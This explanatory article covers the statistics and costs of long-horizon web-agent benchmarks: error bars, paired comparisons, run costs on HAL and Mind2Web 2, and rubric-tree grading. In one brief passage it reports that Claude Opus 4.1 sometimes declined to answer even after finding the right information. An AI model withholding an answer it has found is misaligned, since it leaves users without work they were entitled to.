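# How many queries a long-horizon web-agent benchmark needs when runs and expert grading are expensive

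## What a long web-agent test involves and what a small sample can show

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser for a person, reading pages, clicking and typing until it produces an answer or a finished document. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of queries with a method for grading the results. (Many papers call a query a task, a question or a prompt.) Benchmarks for simple question answering often have thousands of queries, but those for long web work mostly have between 60 and 300, because every attempt takes time and money, and a skilled person may need hours to write one query and the means of grading it. Whether so few are enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

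### One attempt, from query to grade

An attempt, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one agent trying one query once. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 queries for agents on the live web. In one of them, a user who may need knee surgery wants a shortlist of surgeons in New York City. The agent has to start from Google, find surgeons whose own profile page mentions ligament reconstruction or something close to it, keep each of those pages open in a separate tab, and enter the names, hospitals and links for exactly ten surgeons in a spreadsheet. Then it has to add a note on which hospitals appear most often.

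The attempt begins with a Chrome window inside a virtual machine. The software around the model, its scaffold, passes the model a screenshot along with the query and what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as a click or some typing. The scaffold carries the action out, and the loop repeats. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write the full record of an attempt as a sequence:

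o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each o is an observation of the browser (a screenshot, plus the page's underlying structure), each r is the model's reasoning and each a is the action it chose. The loop stops when the model ends it or when the attempt reaches a cap, which Jang and colleagues set at 100 steps. They count each call to the model as one step. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took about two actions per call, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 always took one, so the same number of steps can involve quite different numbers of actions. On the surgeon query, GPT-5.4 took 93 steps, filled the spreadsheet with a single paste, and met all six grading criteria.

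Those six criteria are the query's rubric, the separate requirements an attempt must meet. A language model, called the judge, grades the attempt in place of a person. It receives every screenshot and action and decides on one criterion at a time. Jang and colleagues count an attempt as a perfect success only if it meets every criterion. Other benchmarks check the result with hand-written rules or pay experts to review it.

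The choice of grader can change a score considerably. Lù and colleagues had experts review 1,302 attempts from five web benchmarks. Of the attempts the experts counted as successes, only 55.9% passed under the benchmarks' official rules. A GPT-4o judge passed 83.1% of them, but about three in ten of all the attempts it passed were failures according to the experts. Two experts grading the same attempts agreed 89.3% of the time. The judges tested were those of early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. All the error bars below are calculated as if the grades were correct, so they don't account for a judge's mistakes.

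A long-horizon query takes many steps that depend on one another. The agent must keep track of findings from several sites, break a loose request into parts, and decide when to stop searching and start writing. Jang and colleagues found that agents fully solved almost no queries in about the first 15 steps. Opus 4.6 reached the 100-step cap on 39% of queries, and in six of its twelve zero-score attempts it kept gathering material and never wrote the document. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) describes systems that run for hundreds or even thousands of steps, with a record that grows at each step.

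*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists sources of chance throughout a test: the model samples its words at random, outside services slow down or refuse requests, time limits cut some attempts short, and the grader's matching rules accept some answers and reject others. As a result, an agent may pass a query on one run and fail it on the next. Run-to-run noise is the part of a score that changes when the same agent repeats the same queries.

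### The budget

The cost of building a benchmark and testing agents on it comes to

cost = N × (authoring cost per query + agents × repeats × (execution + grading))

N is the number of queries. Authoring is the one-time cost of preparing a query, which includes writing it, confirming that an answer exists, drafting the rubric, and having a second person check the work. Agents is the number of systems under test, and the same model in two scaffolds counts as two. Repeats is the number of attempts each agent makes at each query. Execution is the cost of running one attempt, mostly model usage (Jang and colleagues estimate about $2.50 for 100 steps of Opus 4.6). Grading is the cost of judging one attempt, whether by a judge model or an expert. A full evaluation is one agent attempting all N queries once.

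The share of the budget that goes to writing queries depends on how many attempts are run and who grades them. Suppose, with invented prices, that a query costs $300 to author, an attempt $3 to run and a judge model $2 to grade it. Testing one agent once on 100 queries costs $30,500, nearly all of it for authoring. Testing twenty agents with three attempts each at every query raises the total to $60,000, half of it for authoring. If an expert grades instead, at $50 per attempt, the total is $348,000 and authoring is less than a tenth. A team with expert graders therefore has a reason to keep the number of queries small every time it tests a new agent, while a team with a cheap judge model has one mainly when it writes the queries. Even without repeats, the eight models that Jang and colleagues compare on 200 queries need 1,600 attempts.

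The formula leaves out upkeep. Pages on the live web change, and somebody has to repair the queries that depend on them.

### Error bars for N queries

Suppose an agent passes a share p of the queries. Had the authors written a different N queries of the same kind, the share would have come out somewhat higher or lower. That part of the score is sampling error, and estimating it takes an assumption about where the queries came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that they are random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. A pass-or-fail result on a random query behaves like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent results divides the variance by N, and the square root gives the standard error:

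SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Across many fresh samples of queries, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. The table below uses p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, so it gives the widest case, in percentage points.

| Queries (N) | Standard error | 95% margin, one agent | 95% margin, gap between two agents on separate samples |
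|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | ±17.9 | ±25.3 |
| 60 | 6.5 | ±12.7 | ±17.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | ±13.9 |
| 130 | 4.4 | ±8.6 | ±12.2 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 | ±9.8 |
| 300 | 2.9 | ±5.7 | ±8.0 |
| 1,266 | 1.4 | ±2.8 | ±3.9 |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many. Going from 60 to 300 queries multiplies the budget by five and cuts the margin from about 13 points to 6. Going on to 1,266, the size of OpenAI's browsing benchmark BrowseComp, multiplies the budget by about four and cuts the margin by another three points.

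The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. If an agent cannot use the date picker on an airline's website, ten queries on that site are closer to one independent query than to ten. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of them.

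### Small samples, and scores near 0 or 100%

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve. With few draws, or a true rate close to 0 or 100%, the possible scores bunch up at the end of the scale and the bell curve fits badly. The formula also uses the observed score to estimate its own error, so an extreme score looks precise, and a score of 0 or 100% appears to have no error at all. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures, gives the example of 180 hits in 180 trials, for which the normal interval is [100%, 100%]. The interval can also include impossible scores. Opus 4.6 fully solved 44 of the 45 easy queries in *Odysseys*, and the normal interval for that result runs from 93.5% to 102.1%.

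Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks with known true success rates and counted how often each kind of confidence interval contained the true rate. With 100 queries, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also fell short. They call this "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems strong for 100 queries, since an interval that misses 7.5% of the time instead of 5% will seldom reverse a conclusion. The criticism is more justified for the subgroups of 20 or 30 queries that benchmark papers often report.

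Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids plugging the observed score into the error term. It collects every true rate p under which the observed score p̂ would be unsurprising, that is, within 1.96 standard errors when the standard error uses p itself. Solving that condition gives the two endpoints, with z = 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the effect of the Wilson interval as adding proxy observations. The centre of a 95% interval is the score after adding about two successes and two failures. This makes little difference with 300 observations. In the paper's worked example, a normal interval of 84.3% to 91.7% becomes 83.8% to 91.2%. The effect is much larger for 44 successes in 45, where the Wilson interval is 88.4% to 99.6%. For the 180 out of 180 in *LatentMD*,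 the interval is 97.9% to 100%.

A Bayesian interval gives nearly the same result by a different method. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible and the agent then passed S of N queries, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the middle 95% of it is the interval. For 44 passes in 45 queries, the interval is 88.5% to 99.5%. Bowyer and colleagues tried true rates that did not match their uniform prior and found that coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal interval, which addresses the usual objection that the prior is arbitrary. They recommend either method.

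Long web tasks produce many zeros, and these have a shortcut of their own. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model for operating screens, had no perfect success on the 109 hard queries in *Odysseys*. If its true rate on such queries were p, the chance of failing all N would be (1 − p)^N. The largest rate that still leaves this chance at 5% solves

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore p ≈ 3/N. This is the rule of three. It puts the upper limit for UI-TARS at 3/109, or about 2.8%. With 30 queries and no success the limit is 10%, with 60 it is 5% and with 300 it is 1%. A set of 60 therefore cannot reliably separate an agent that never succeeds from one that succeeds on one query in 25. The rule works in reverse for a perfect score, where the true rate may be as low as 1 − 3/N. (Wilson's limit is slightly looser because it divides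 the 5% between the two ends.)

The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts at a single query. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that when every attempt fails, the estimated standard error is zero, but this doesn't establish that the agent can never succeed. The shortcut is too rough for such small counts, but solving the exact equation shows that five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 45%.

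### Two agents on the same queries

People mostly read benchmarks to learn which of two agents is better. If each agent had its own sample of queries, the errors would add:

SE of the gap = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The error in the difference between two similar scores is 1.41 times the error in one score, and the last column of the table above uses this factor. With 100 queries each, two agents near 50% need to be about 14 points apart for the difference to exceed the margin of error.

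Agents on one benchmark face the same queries, though, which makes their scores easier to compare. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's may have been easier, a possibility that giving both students the same exam rules out. When agents A and B share queries, the variance of the gap between their scores is lower by 2 × Cov(A, B) than it would be with separate queries, and this reduction grows as the queries that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other.

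Here are two invented results on 100 queries. In both, agent A passes 50 and agent B passes 40.

| Outcome on a query | Agents that find the same queries hard | Agents whose successes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 35 | 20 |
| Only A passes | 15 | 30 |
| Only B passes | 5 | 20 |
| Both fail | 45 | 30 |
| Gap, A minus B | 10 points | 10 points |
| 95% margin on the gap | ±8.5 | ±13.7 |

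Queries on which the agents agree add nothing to the gap, so the evidence lies in the disagreements. Write b for the queries that only A passes and c for those that only B passes. The paired standard error is

√((b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²) / √N

which is 4.4 points for the first pair of agents and 7.0 for the second. A ten-point lead clears its margin in one case and fails to in the other, although the headline scores are identical. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from a leaderboard that prints only totals, which is a good reason to publish results query by query.

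McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for this purpose, uses the two disagreement counts, b and c, to compute (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). The gap is significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. The first pair gives 4.05, just above the threshold, and the second gives 1.62, below it. With so few disagreements, one can also calculate the probability exactly. If each disagreement were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time.

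Wang measured how much pairing helps on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the paired error of the gap between two models was close to the error of one model's score alone. On HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, pairing lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 11 points to 8, and averaging over repeated answers lowers it further. By this rule of thumb, the one-agent column in the table of margins also applies to the gap between two agents on the same queries, giving a margin of about 13 points at N = 60 and 7 at N = 200. Wang's examples are coding and mathematics tests. On the live web, two agents may see different versions of a page on different days, which would weaken the pairing somewhat.

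Pairing does not correct for making many comparisons. Eight agents make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still be expected to declare one or two of those pairs different. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and corrects for the multiple comparisons. After the correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

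### These queries, or queries like them

"Agent A passes more of these 200 queries than agent B" and "agent A is better at this kind of web work" are different claims with different error bars. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Sometimes only benchmark accuracy matters, as in Wang's example of a driving-theory test whose questions are public. Far more often, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* observes, people report a number about particular items because they expect it to hold beyond them.

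The difference shows in the variance of a score. If an agent makes K attempts at each of N queries, then

variance = (between-query variance + within-query variance / K) / N

Between-query variance measures how much the agent's true chance of success differs from one query to the next. Within-query variance is the run-to-run noise. A claim about the fixed set involves only the second term, and more attempts can make that as small as anyone cares to pay for. A claim about the wider population involves both, and no number of attempts removes the first. (How many repeats are worth buying is a separate question.)

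Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 queries with 20 attempts at each. The standard error is 7.3 points for the population claim and 2.0 for the fixed-set claim, which needs only the run-to-run part. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate queries gives 2.5, which is wrong for both claims and far too small for the population claim. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake when they print a standard error that divides by queries times attempts, though they warn against pooling repeats this way elsewhere in the same paper.

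With one attempt per query, the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/N) already includes both terms, so it suits claims about the wider population of queries but is too wide for claims about the fixed set. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the population its queries represent.

All of this assumes that the queries are a random sample from some population, which is not true of most benchmarks. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used any random sampling. More than half (55.2%) chose items at least partly by deliberate targeting, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was readily available. People who write web queries have good reasons to choose them by hand, since they want tasks that are hard, checkable and safe to run on real sites. But it is then unclear what the interval estimates. *Caveats for using statistical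 significance tests in research assessments* (2011) raises this objection about citation statistics, where researchers end up defining the super-population, circularly, as whatever population the data would have come from if they had been a random sample.

Miller calls the super-population hypothetical. Supposing that the queries were drawn at random from it gives a rough minimum for the uncertainty, the amount that chance would contribute even if selection were ideal. (A set carefully balanced by topic can do a little better than a random one.) There is little point in debating the sample's finer faults if the gap between two agents is smaller than this minimum, but if the gap is larger, those faults still have to be addressed separately.

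The most important of them is coverage, meaning how much of the intended range of topics, sites, skills and difficulty the queries represent. Milletarì and Kundu imagine a population in which the agent completes three quarters of the tasks 20% of the time and the other quarter 80% of the time. Its true success rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. If a benchmark includes equal numbers of each kind for variety, the score will settle at 50%, which is 15 points above the true rate. With 1,266 queries, the interval around that score would be roughly 47% to 53%. Adding more queries in the same proportions would narrow the interval without correcting the error, which is part of why Bean and colleagues argue that a smaller, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one.

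Benchmark designers who know the real proportions can reweight the two kinds of task and recover the 35%. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of task that the set leaves out. Jang and colleagues, for instance, screened their source material for login requirements, so the margin of ±7 points for 200 queries doesn't apply to tasks that require a login.

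## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what a full evaluation costs

The budget example in the previous section used invented prices, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) provides real ones. A team led from Princeton University built HAL to run many agents on many benchmarks with the same software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. The benchmarks cover web browsing, coding, scientific research and customer service. HAL's software logs every call to a model and calculates its cost from the number of tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. It also spreads the attempts over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts the running time from weeks to hours.

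That left money as the main constraint. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so Kapoor and colleagues ran most agents only once on each benchmark. They also left Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study, out of the largest web benchmark. They estimated that including it would cost about $20,000, half the cost of all the runs they did.

### The three web benchmarks

Online Mind2Web has 300 everyday tasks, such as applying the right filters in an online shop, on 136 live websites. GAIA has questions with short, unambiguous answers that take reasoning, web searches and other tools to find. AssistantBench has questions that would take a person several minutes of browsing to answer, such as which eatery still open at 11pm on Wednesdays is closest to a certain state park.

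| Benchmark | Queries used | Queries in the full set | Full evaluations | Cost of one full evaluation | 95% margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 300 | 22 | $5 to $1,610 | ±5.7 |
| GAIA | 165 | 450 | 23 | $8 to $1,686 | ±7.6 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 214 | 12 | $2 to $780 | ±17.1 |

Kapoor and colleagues used only the public parts of GAIA and AssistantBench because the official leaderboards score agents on private questions, not to save money. They warn that the private questions may be a different mix. One of the coding benchmarks is a smaller version made to be cheap, with 50 tasks chosen at random from 500. Because the AssistantBench answers are public, the agent came across the answer to its query online in eight attempts, either in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper.

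The 22 full evaluations on Online Mind2Web cost about $9,900, a quarter of the total cost. They average just over $450 each, compared with $13 for the cheapest of the nine benchmarks, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks.

### Two points apart in score, ninefold in cost

The two highest-scoring agents on Online Mind2Web differed widely in cost. OpenAI's GPT-5 in SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, completed 127 of the 300 queries (42.3%) for $171, or $0.57 per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, a browser-automation scaffold, completed 120 (40.0%) for $1,577, or $5.26 per attempt.

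The agents' scores differ by seven queries, or 2.3 points. Both agents faced the same queries, so by Wang's rule of thumb the margin is about ±5.6 points, more than twice the gap. In McNemar's test, b and c are the numbers of queries that only the leading agent and only the other agent solved. With b − c = 7, the lead is significant at the 5% level only if (7 − 1)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84, which requires b + c to be 9 or less. The agents would therefore need the same result on at least 291 of the 300 queries, which is implausible for two different models in different scaffolds on live websites.

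Shrinking the margin to 2.3 points would take about 1,700 queries. Running both agents on that many would cost about $10,000, and the comparison would still miss a real gap of that size about half the time. This pair is not unusual, since the top six agents, which score from 42.3% down to 38.3%, are all within ±5.6 points of the leader. Their evaluations cost between $171 and $1,610 each.

Most of the difference in cost comes from the scaffold. Switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplied the cost by 6.4 for Sonnet 4, which cost $246 in SeeAct, and by 4.3 for GPT-5, which cost $736 in Browser-Use. Within the same scaffold, Sonnet 4 cost 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as GPT-5.

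The exact ratio is uncertain. According to a notice dated 5 October 2026 on Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* page, some model responses were counted twice in the logs, which doubled the reported cost of some agents but not others. The team has not yet recalculated the figures. If the error affects only the Sonnet 4 agent, the ratio falls from 9.2 to 4.6, and if it affects only the GPT-5 agent, the ratio rises to 18. The GPT-5 agent is much cheaper in every case. The double counting may also have inflated the $40,000 total.

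Three hundred queries are enough to detect larger differences. GPT-5 scored 42.3% in SeeAct and 32.0% in Browser-Use, a gap that exceeds even the margin for separate samples (±7.7). Sometimes 33 queries are enough, as in Princeton University's *AssistantBench* table, where OpenAI's o3 scores 38.8% for $15 and Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort scores 13.8% for $780. That 25-point gap exceeds the margin of about ±20 for separate samples. But it may not reflect a difference in browsing skill, because the benchmark's prompt includes an instruction not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information.

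Higher reasoning effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which the paper's abstract describes as reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. That is close to what chance alone would give, because at least half of the comparisons would be expected to come out equal or lower if effort made no difference.

The most expensive GAIA evaluation cost about $2,829, or $17 per question, and scored 28.5%. It ran o3, which cost $2 per million input tokens, in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. This evaluation is not in the paper's table, which lists o3 in another scaffold with a score of 32.7% for $136. The $2,829 cost and 28.5% score come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an EvalEval Coalition essay on Hugging Face that uses figures from the live leaderboard as of April 2026.

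### Why long attempts are expensive

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so in the simplest design the scaffold resends the query and the entire history at every step. If each step adds s tokens to the history, the first call sends s tokens, the second 2s, and so on. Over n steps the input adds up to

s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1)/2

For long attempts, the total number of input tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the model's output grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 25-step attempt uses 0.65 million input tokens and a 100-step attempt uses 10.1 million, more than fifteen times as many. At GPT-5's 2025 price of $1.25 per million input tokens, the input cost rises from 81 cents to $12.63. At the $15 per million that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.1, it rises from $9.75 to about $150.

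The formula also gives a rough idea of how long the attempts in the $2,829 evaluation were. If nearly all the money went on input, the $17 spent per question bought about 8.6 million tokens. By the formula, an attempt would use that many in 92 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to the context, which is within the scaffold's limit of 200 steps.

Caching and trimming both reduce the bill. With caching, the provider stores the processed history and charges less when it is reused. Trimming means sending the model less input, for instance by dropping old steps from the history. The table compares the two, using a hypothetical 90% discount on cached input.

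| What the agent sends at each step | 25 steps | 100 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, all at full price | 0.65 million | 10.1 million | 15.5 times |
| Full history, repeated part at a tenth of the price | 0.11 million | 1.19 million | 10.8 times |
| Only the last ten steps | 0.41 million | 1.91 million | 4.7 times |

The second row counts a cached token as a tenth of a token. Caching makes every attempt cheaper, but the cost still grows with the square of the length once the attempt is long enough. Keeping only a fixed number of recent steps makes the cost grow roughly in proportion to length, but the agent may lose information it needs. The two methods are hard to combine because a cache works only while the beginning of the history stays the same, and dropping old steps changes it. HAL's published costs leave out caching discounts, so they overstate what someone using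 a cache would pay. Jang and colleagues estimate $2.50 for 100 steps of Opus 4.6, far below the full-history figures above, which suggests that their agent sends, or is billed for, much less than its full history.

Another way to cut costs is to shorten the text that each step adds. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a version of OpenAI's browsing benchmark in which agents search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, which removes the fees for live web search. Each search returns five documents, which at full length would average about 26,000 words in total. To stay within budget, Chen and colleagues cut each document to its first 512 tokens. For 86.5% of the queries, at least one document containing the answer still had it within those tokens. For the other 13.5%, the answer was cut off, which made the benchmark somewhat harder for reasons unrelated to the agents'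 skill.

### Two bills from 2026

In the more recent *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) ran 16 models once on each of 100 long search queries, most of them adapted from existing benchmarks, including 29 from AssistantBench. The 1,600 attempts took 1,037 hours to run and 318 to grade, or 1,355 hours in all. Many ran in parallel, so the calendar time was shorter. The estimated cost was $2,943, or $1.84 per attempt, which happens to match HAL's average.

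| Part of the work | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 2,783 million | 60 million | $1,812 |
| Checking the answers | 157 million | 118 million | $677 |
| Locating errors in the logs | 102 million | 45 million | $454 |

The cost of running the agents follows the pattern of the formula. The agents read 46 tokens for every one they wrote, and input accounted for 90% of the cost of running them. An attempt averaged about 47 calls and 1.7 million input tokens, which matches the formula's result for a step of about 1,500 tokens. The cost is an upper estimate because Liu and colleagues assumed that every call resent the full history and used uncached prices from 23 October 2026, but it excludes web-search fees, hosting, labour and the experiments used to develop the method.

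Grading accounted for 38% of the total cost. The judge model opens the pages that an answer cites and checks each part of the answer against them, so it reads a lot of text and writes more than the agents did. Of the grading cost, $454 went to a separate analysis that traces wrong answers back through the agent's log. A team that only wanted scores could skip this analysis, which would reduce grading to 27% of a smaller total.

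The cheapest of the 16 models was GPT-6-Luna-Pro, at about $10 for all 100 attempts. GPT-6.1-Sol cost $278, or 28 times as much. They scored 65.9 and 68.8 out of 100, respectively, and the 95% interval for the difference on the same queries is −5.7 to 12.0. This repeats the Online Mind2Web result with newer models and a third as many queries. Grading averaged about $71 per model, so with an agent as cheap as Luna-Pro, most of the money goes to grading, and an even cheaper agent would hardly lower the cost of adding queries.

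*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of costs. Wang and colleagues measured how often search agents find a benchmark's answers on the web instead of working them out. They spent $858, including $221 on the judge model. Their main agent, the open model Tongyi DeepResearch, cost $384 for 6,803 medical questions, or about six cents each. Google's Gemini Deep Research cost $200 for at most 200 questions. Because of such prices, they limited the commercial agents to 200 questions in total.

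On 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark, Gemini opened a page containing both the question and its answer 60% of the time, compared with 9% for the commercial agent Step Deep Research and zero for Valyu, another commercial agent. The Wilson interval for 60 in 100 is 50% to 69%, and by the rule of three Valyu's true rate on such questions could be as high as 3%. These ranges are far apart, so more questions would not have changed the conclusion. The same 100 questions provide little evidence about which agent is more accurate, since Gemini scored 99% and Step 93%.

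### Does cost shut out outside evaluators?

EvalEval argues in an essay for Hugging Face that cost now decides who can test AI agents. Academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists run out of money before they reach technical limits, and a single GAIA evaluation can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. One evaluation is not enough, because agents are inconsistent. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, success can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs. Running all of HAL eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Methods that shrink ordinary question-answering tests a hundredfold or more have saved only a factor of 2 to 3.5 on agent benchmarks. EvalEval concludes that reliable numbers will come mainly from the companies that build the models, and that outside checks will be partial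 or missing unless someone pays for them.

Few evaluators would need to spend the full $320,000, although the arithmetic behind it is right. It covers eight repeats of every agent on every benchmark, including agents that cost more and score worse than others on the same list. Kapoor and colleagues found that the most expensive agent was an efficient choice (one that no combination of cheaper agents could match) on only one of the nine benchmarks. Eight full evaluations of GPT-5 in SeeAct on Online Mind2Web would cost about $1,400. Repeats don't reduce sampling error, so they are most useful for measuring consistency.

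Still, a safety institute that wants to know what Opus 4.1 can do can't substitute a cheaper model, but it can look for a cheaper scaffold. Sonnet 4 cost 84% less in SeeAct than in Browser-Use and scored 3.3 points lower, which is within the margin of error. But the institute doesn't know beforehand which scaffolds will suit a new model, and a poor choice could make the model look less capable than it is. GPT-5, for example, scored ten points lower in Browser-Use than in SeeAct.

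The price of reaching a given score has dropped quickly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. The best GAIA result in the 2025 paper was 64.8% for $666, while Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists 74.5% for $178, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But testing the strongest model may not be getting cheaper. GPT-6.1-Sol cost $2.78 per attempt in October 2026, before grading, and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost 57 cents a year earlier. The queries and scaffolds differ, so these figures don't measure how much prices rose, but they give no sign that the newest models are getting cheaper to test. Repeating all of *LongSearchEval* eight times would cost about $23,500 at uncached prices, which is a lot for a student but ordinary for a research grant.

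EvalEval's preferred remedy is sharing logs, so that several groups don't pay for the same attempts. It estimates that using each expensive log just twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. The HAL team already publishes the full logs of its attempts. It encrypts them so that web crawlers don't pick up the benchmark queries, and provides instructions for decrypting them. Other researchers have since used HAL's results to study how scores vary and which queries a benchmark can drop, without paying for the attempts again. Logs can also reveal mistakes that aren't visible in the scores. After spending about $1,000 on one customer-service scaffold, Kapoor and colleagues discovered from the logs that its built-in examples came from the test itself, and they threw the results out.

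However, an old log can't replace a test of a new model. It may not even describe the current version of an old model, since providers sometimes change a model without renaming it. Together AI, which hosts open models, did this with DeepSeek R1 on the day an update came out. When a developer publishes logs of its own model, outsiders can check the grading, but they have to trust that the developer ran the test fairly and didn't select the best attempts.

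Providers' usage limits are another obstacle. At the time of the study, Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 of usage a month, even for its highest customer tier, and larger evaluations needed special approval. The proposed Opus 4.1 runs would have used four months' allowance. HAL also depended partly on free usage from OpenAI and Google, whose models it tests.

The leaderboard had grown to 26,597 attempts by April 2026 and had the same number in November. The Princeton University team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, and it doesn't give cost as the reason. The newest model in the Online Mind2Web table dates from August 2025, so anyone who wants a comparable figure for a 2026 model has to pay to run the attempts.

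## Mind2Web 2: 130 queries built with 1,000 hours of labour

HAL's $40,000 paid for running agents on queries that other teams had already written. For *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a team from Ohio State University and Amazon spent at least 1,000 hours building 130 queries and the programs that grade them, or about 7.7 hours per query. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, each query would cost just over $300, close to the hypothetical authoring price in the first budget example.

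The benchmark tests systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which search the web on their own and return an answer with links to its sources. In one query, the user has a budget of $200 to $600 for five white pieces of furniture from IKEA: a two-door wardrobe, a bed frame, a floor lamp, a desk and a chair. Many combinations would qualify, and they change with IKEA's stock and prices, so nobody can write the answer in advance.

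### From an idea to an accepted query

Three groups of experienced computer science students or professionals worked on the queries. Proposers started from their own search needs or from a list of domains, and supplied a draft answer or useful links. A query had to be something a person might want to know, take at least five minutes of human effort, and have criteria that a grader could check against the cited pages. Refinement experts then revised each query with its proposer or dropped it. Finally, at least two other annotators carried out each remaining query in full, looking for ambiguous wording and overlooked cases. The team kept a query only if two of these annotators approved it.

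Gou and colleagues don't break down the 1,000 hours, which average 7.7 hours per query. In their later study of human performance, people took an average of 18 minutes per query, so two complete attempts would account for less than 40 minutes of the 7.7 hours. Most of the rest presumably went on revising the wording, on ideas the team rejected, and on the grading programs.

### The rubric tree

Although the team couldn't know the answers in advance, it did know what a correct answer would have to contain. It wrote this down for each query as a tree. The leaves are simple checks that score 0 or 1, and every other node gets its score from the nodes directly below it, its children. A critical child is a requirement that the parent can't do without, while a non-critical child earns partial credit. The score s(v) of a node v is:

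- 0, if any critical child scores below 1
- the average of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1
- 1, if all the children are critical and all of them score 1

Gou and colleagues call this "gate-then-average". Critical children only open or close the gate and don't count towards the average. Some nodes are also sequential, so one failure fails everything after it. For example, when an agent has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, checking the address is pointless if the paper is wrong.

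A simplified tree for the IKEA query has 17 checks. The total price is a critical child of the root, and the five pieces of furniture are non-critical children. Each piece has three critical checks (it comes from IKEA, it is white, and its price matches the cited page), and the wardrobe has a fourth, that it has two doors.

| Answer | Checks passed | Plain share | Gate-then-average score |
|---|---|---|---|
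| The desk is black and the lamp's price is wrong | 15 of 17 | 88% | 0.6 |
| Every piece is right, but the total is $650 | 16 of 17 | 94% | 0 |
| Everything is right | 17 of 17 | 100% | 1 |

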